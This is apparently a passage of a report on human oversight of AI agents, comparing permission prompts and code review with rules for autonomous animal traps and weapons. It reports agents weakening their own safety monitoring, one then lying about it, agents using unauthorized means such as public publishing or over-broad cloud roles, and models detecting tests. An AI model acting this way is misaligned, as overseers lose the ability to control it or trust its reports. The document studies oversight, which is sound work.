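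Under this arrangement, a machine checks every act, and the person mostly hears about the acts it has blocked. Because of that check, this is not quite policy-level authorization.

The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. If the testers had caught 13.6% of those 116 commands, they would have refused about 16. The commands that the classifier missed therefore seem to have been harder for people too, as a blurred picture from a camera-based trap might be.

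Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, found that about 10% of its sessions included a block, which suggests the interruptions are tolerable there.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions in which people approved each action, 6.3% contained a serious harmful act that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode, a model graded the sessions, and flagged sessions are not typical.

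Claude Code can present a plan for the whole task before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual requests for approval. Some of the gap must come from plans being easier to disagree with, since a user may reject a safe plan because it is not what they wanted. Still, the gap fits the view that human judgement does most good early, when the person is thinking about the whole job.

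### When the amount of code doubled

People have much more time to review finished code than to answer a permission request. A developer who wants to change a program normally submits the change as a pull request, which waits until somebody accepts it. Like an animal in a live-capture trap, the change can wait until the next morning with nothing lost.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling output with AI. The company met the target in ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and by then AI had written about 90% of them. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

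The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. Humans left written comments on about 39% at first and 21% by the end, and approved about half without comment throughout. The share reviewed by automated reviewers rose from 19% to 84%.

The number of unreviewed pull requests grew more than these percentages suggest. For every 100 pull requests in the early period, there were about 310 at the end. If the first set of percentages applied in early 2025, the number that no human had looked at rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing more work but still falling behind.

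The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did follow-up fixes. Perhaps the extra code was good enough that less review did no harm, just as having a person check the Felixers with AI cameras in Sturt would have prevented no false firings. But as He and colleagues acknowledge, counting reversals misses many defects, and poor review might make people slower to notice changes that should be reversed.

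Public projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review at 224 organisations that publish AI software. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and this rate barely changed after 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI, though the gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor. The clearest drop was among "fleet operators", who run many agents at once. Other people reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests, down from about 50% before agents came into use.

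Volume was one of the easier problems for trap programmes because one person could answer requests from 1,800 Felixers in about an hour a night. It is the main problem in code review, even though reviewers can take as long as they like over each item.

### Instructions that agents read too widely

When an agent works without approvals, its instructions serve as its authorization. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the cause might be "benign" persistence in finishing a task, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

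The people who gave those instructions were probably not thinking about monitoring. Any approval leaves things out, as the New South Wales order on the Felixer leaves out the software version. But a Felixer does not interpret the order, and it can only spray gel or not spray, whatever the order omits. An AI agent has to infer what its user would want from a few sentences, and where they leave something out, it may do something the user would never have agreed to.

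Anthropic gives milder examples from its own offices, in which the classifier stopped an agent from pursuing an authorized task by unauthorized means. One agent could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Another was supposed to give somebody read-only access to billing records but chose a role with full control of the whole cloud account.

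### Weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons in a way that fits a Felixer almost exactly. Its *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* describes a weapon that strikes once its sensors match something nearby to a general "target profile". The user does not choose the specific target, and does not know which one it will be or exactly when or where the weapon will fire.

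ICRC (2026) proposes a treaty on autonomous weapons that would not require a person to approve every use. It would ban weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict or explain, and weapons that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would be legal within limits on the type of target and on how long, how widely and on what scale they operate. Armies could use them only where there are no civilians, and a person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off. An army could therefore authorize a weapon in advance to attack objects such as missiles or tanks, but a person would have to choose each human target. The argument that somebody must consider every life before ending it is much stronger for people than for stoats, and a low error rate does not refute it.

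Government experts have been drafting similar limits in Geneva under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their December 2025 working draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to achieve it, most of which have a counterpart in the Felixer's rules.

| What to limit | UN experts' draft, December 2025 | Felixer rules in Australia |
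|---|---|---|
| Targets | Types of target, and military objects only | Feral cats |
| Area | Geographical scope, inside a defined perimeter | Locations that an officer has assessed, or specified Crown land |
| Time | Duration of the operation | No arming in the whelping season where dingoes are protected |
| Number of firings | Number of engagements the weapon may carry out by itself | Ten cartridges, in most cases |
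| New versions | Legal review of changes that significantly affect targeting | The New South Wales order leaves the version open |

The draft handles new versions better than the New South Wales order does. It also says that a weapon must not be able to change its own mission significantly unless a person intervenes. It directs states to reduce automation bias as far as possible but doesn't specify how.

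The experts adopted a final text by consensus in early September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at nearly 130. The final text may omit some of the December limits. In an automatic transcript of a later meeting, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complains that a few delegations introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs disappeared. Russia's delegate welcomes the text but sees no need for new restrictions, and would let each state decide what human control means.

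The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had asked governments for binding rules, a call they renewed in August "with even greater urgency", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. But the November conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. Decisions there need consensus, so any country can block one. New Zealand, which allows AI traps into kea habitat, was one of the seven countries that had proposed starting treaty negotiations. Allowing the traps is consistent with that proposal if the objection is to machines that choose human targets.

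Defense Department Directive 3000.09 sets U.S. policy on autonomous weapons. The directive, which dates from 2012 and had its last major update in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not specify what level is appropriate. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them, which amounts to policy-level authorization. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike.

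Some defensive weapons could hardly work without advance approval. *Warfare* (2026) cites the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which may allow a person to intervene but react far faster than anyone could. Their operators are in the same position as someone trying to approve a Felixer's shot while the cat walks past.

### A person's final decision in the Iran war

Many military AI systems find and rank possible targets but leave a person to decide whether to attack, so they are not autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a campaign paper, notes that reports have linked such systems to serious harm to civilians, for example in US operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza.

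The best-known case comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

The cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The system reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in that strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO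 says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. People may have spent longer than that on the school, because many would have worked at the same time and officers may have prepared some of the targets weeks before. The published accounts don't establish how long the person who approved the strike looked at it, or what they saw.

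If the reports about old intelligence are right, more time with the same file might not have helped. A person who approves a strike from a record that wrongly lists a school as a military building has the same false information as the software. The trapper in eastern England who opens a mink trap can see the animal, and so can catch a mistake that would not show up in the paperwork. For a target in another country, somebody would have to get newer pictures or another source, and the approval step helps only if it gives them a reason and the time to do so.

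### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers civilian uses but not military ones. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or asylum. The company that sells such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The amount of oversight required depends on the risk, the context and how independently the system acts.

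For most systems, therefore, the act requires that a competent person be able to intervene, not that a person approve each decision. An AI trap would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, because the act's list of high-risk uses covers effects on people. Its software might still qualify as high-risk if it counted as a safety component of a machine.

Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system's output. This is a modest aim, since Skitka's students still followed many wrong instructions after hearing about the bias. The article does not require anyone to measure how many wrong outputs the overseers catch, although a company could do that fairly cheaply with planted cases.

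The act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people from a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Requiring separate checks makes sense, since Skitka's pairs caught no more errors than students who worked alone. But if both people compare the same blurred picture with the same passport photograph, they may both mistake a strong resemblance for a match, so the second check adds less than it would if their errors were independent.

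EU or national law can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate. A wrong match in these fields can lead to someone being detained, so the check may be missing in some of the places where it would do the most good.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act to simplify its introduction. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include biometric identification. The rules start in August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery and medical devices.

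### What carries over from traps

The figures on coding agents fit the evidence from radiologists, flight simulators and searches for rare targets. When a machine is nearly always right and often asks for approval, the person approving its actions misses most of its mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment, this happened within a single session, and people who had the choice often stopped answering altogether.

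The experiment's method would be useful elsewhere. It changes the text of a request, but the dangerous command never runs, so nobody is harmed. A company could occasionally test its own developers this way and tell them afterwards, as airports do with fictitious bombs, to learn how many dangerous requests its reviewers stop. An army could run a similar test with false targets in an exercise. Without such measurements, nobody knows how much protection a human's final decision provides.

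The rule for when to ask a person also applies, with different numbers, to a developer approving commands. Suppose a developer costs A$60 an hour and takes five seconds to answer a request, so each request costs about eight cents, and one command in 10,000 is dangerous. With no classifier, and a person who refuses 13.6% of dangerous commands, asking pays for itself when a dangerous command does more than about A$6,100 of damage. With Anthropic's classifier in place, the person stops only six more of 1,053 dangerous commands, and the damage would have to be more than about A$146,000. Both figures leave out broken concentration and wrongly refused commands, so the real thresholds are higher.

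Most commands in an ordinary project could not do that much damage, but some could. Anthropic's classifier once stopped an agent from shutting down processes on about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and deleting training jobs that were using hundreds of expensive processors. Checking acts like that is worth five seconds of even a poor reviewer's time. A reviewer who gets one such request a week should also do better than one who has already answered 50 requests that afternoon.

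Some people already work this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets the agent run by itself for all his own coding but approves each action when the work affects other teams. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A land agency makes a similar distinction when it uses Felixers in open desert and cage traps where there are Tasmanian devils.

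Counting also lets people correct a machine, whether it is a trap or an agent. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked Anthropic's classifier with invented dangerous acts. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and the share of these acts it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. Fergus's upgraded animal classifier had the same fault on a larger scale, improving overall but getting worse with roe deer.

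Test results go out of date faster for agents than for traps. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, compared the versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents available on 17 July 2026. By the time Anthropic published the results three weeks later, OpenAI had released a new version of the tested feature.

### Where a trap is a poor guide

A Felixer can make two mistakes, firing at the wrong thing or failing to fire at a cat. A reviewer can use the photographs to count both and divide by the number of passes. There is no complete list of what an AI agent might do wrong. For example, a tester might never have thought to check whether an agent would publish a private report because an upload failed. Advance approval is therefore weaker for agents, because it depends on people knowing roughly what they are approving. Planted test cases are weaker too, because Becker's students got better mainly at finding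 the letters that the researchers had planted.

Agents are easier to test than traps in one respect, because they act so often that a company can collect 3,000 clean actions in an afternoon. Collecting that many with a rare marsupial would take years. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean actions show a rate of serious mistakes below one in a thousand. But a mistake that could destroy a company's data needs a much lower rate, perhaps one in a million, and showing that would take three million clean actions of the kind the agent will perform in real use. Most mistakes are also small, so an average from ordinary use is weak evidence about the rare serious ones. The harm from a trap is more limited, since even a badly faulty Felixer can only empty its cartridges.

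Tests of an AI agent are less trustworthy than tests of a trap. A Felixer runs the same algorithms in photo-only mode as when it is armed. An agent also runs the same model in tests and in real use, but its behavior depends on everything it reads, which may include signs that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become better at telling tests from real use. If an agent behaves well only when it detects a test, a long clean test record may be very weak evidence of how it will behave in real use, and extending that record won't help.

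An agent can also interfere with its own oversight. A Felixer can't lower its own threshold or delete a photograph of a bilby, and its record of a firing is as reliable as its camera. The OpenAI agents weakened the monitoring, and one then gave a false account of what it had done. People who review an agent's work afterwards therefore need records that the agent can't change, and they shouldn't rely on the agent's summary. The UN experts' draft includes a similar precaution, a rule against weapons that change their own missions.

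If nobody can foresee an agent's mistakes, there is a fair case for having a person approve each act when the acts are few and serious. That doesn't work for hundreds of requests a day, because testers who saw clearly dangerous commands approved 86% of them, and a command that publishes a file to the wrong place is much harder to recognise as a mistake than a kangaroo in a photograph meant to show a cat.

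A different part of the trap rules may be more useful. Western Australia's voucher rule keeps the poison out of a Felixer until an assessor has approved its use, so a software fault can't poison an animal before then. People can limit an AI agent in the same way, by giving it an account that can read billing records but not change them, or by withholding the password to the live database until a person has reviewed its plan. These limits still work if the agent misreads its instructions, and they don't depend on anybody staying alert. The drawback is that an agent without the password can't fix the database overnight if nobody is available to review its plan.
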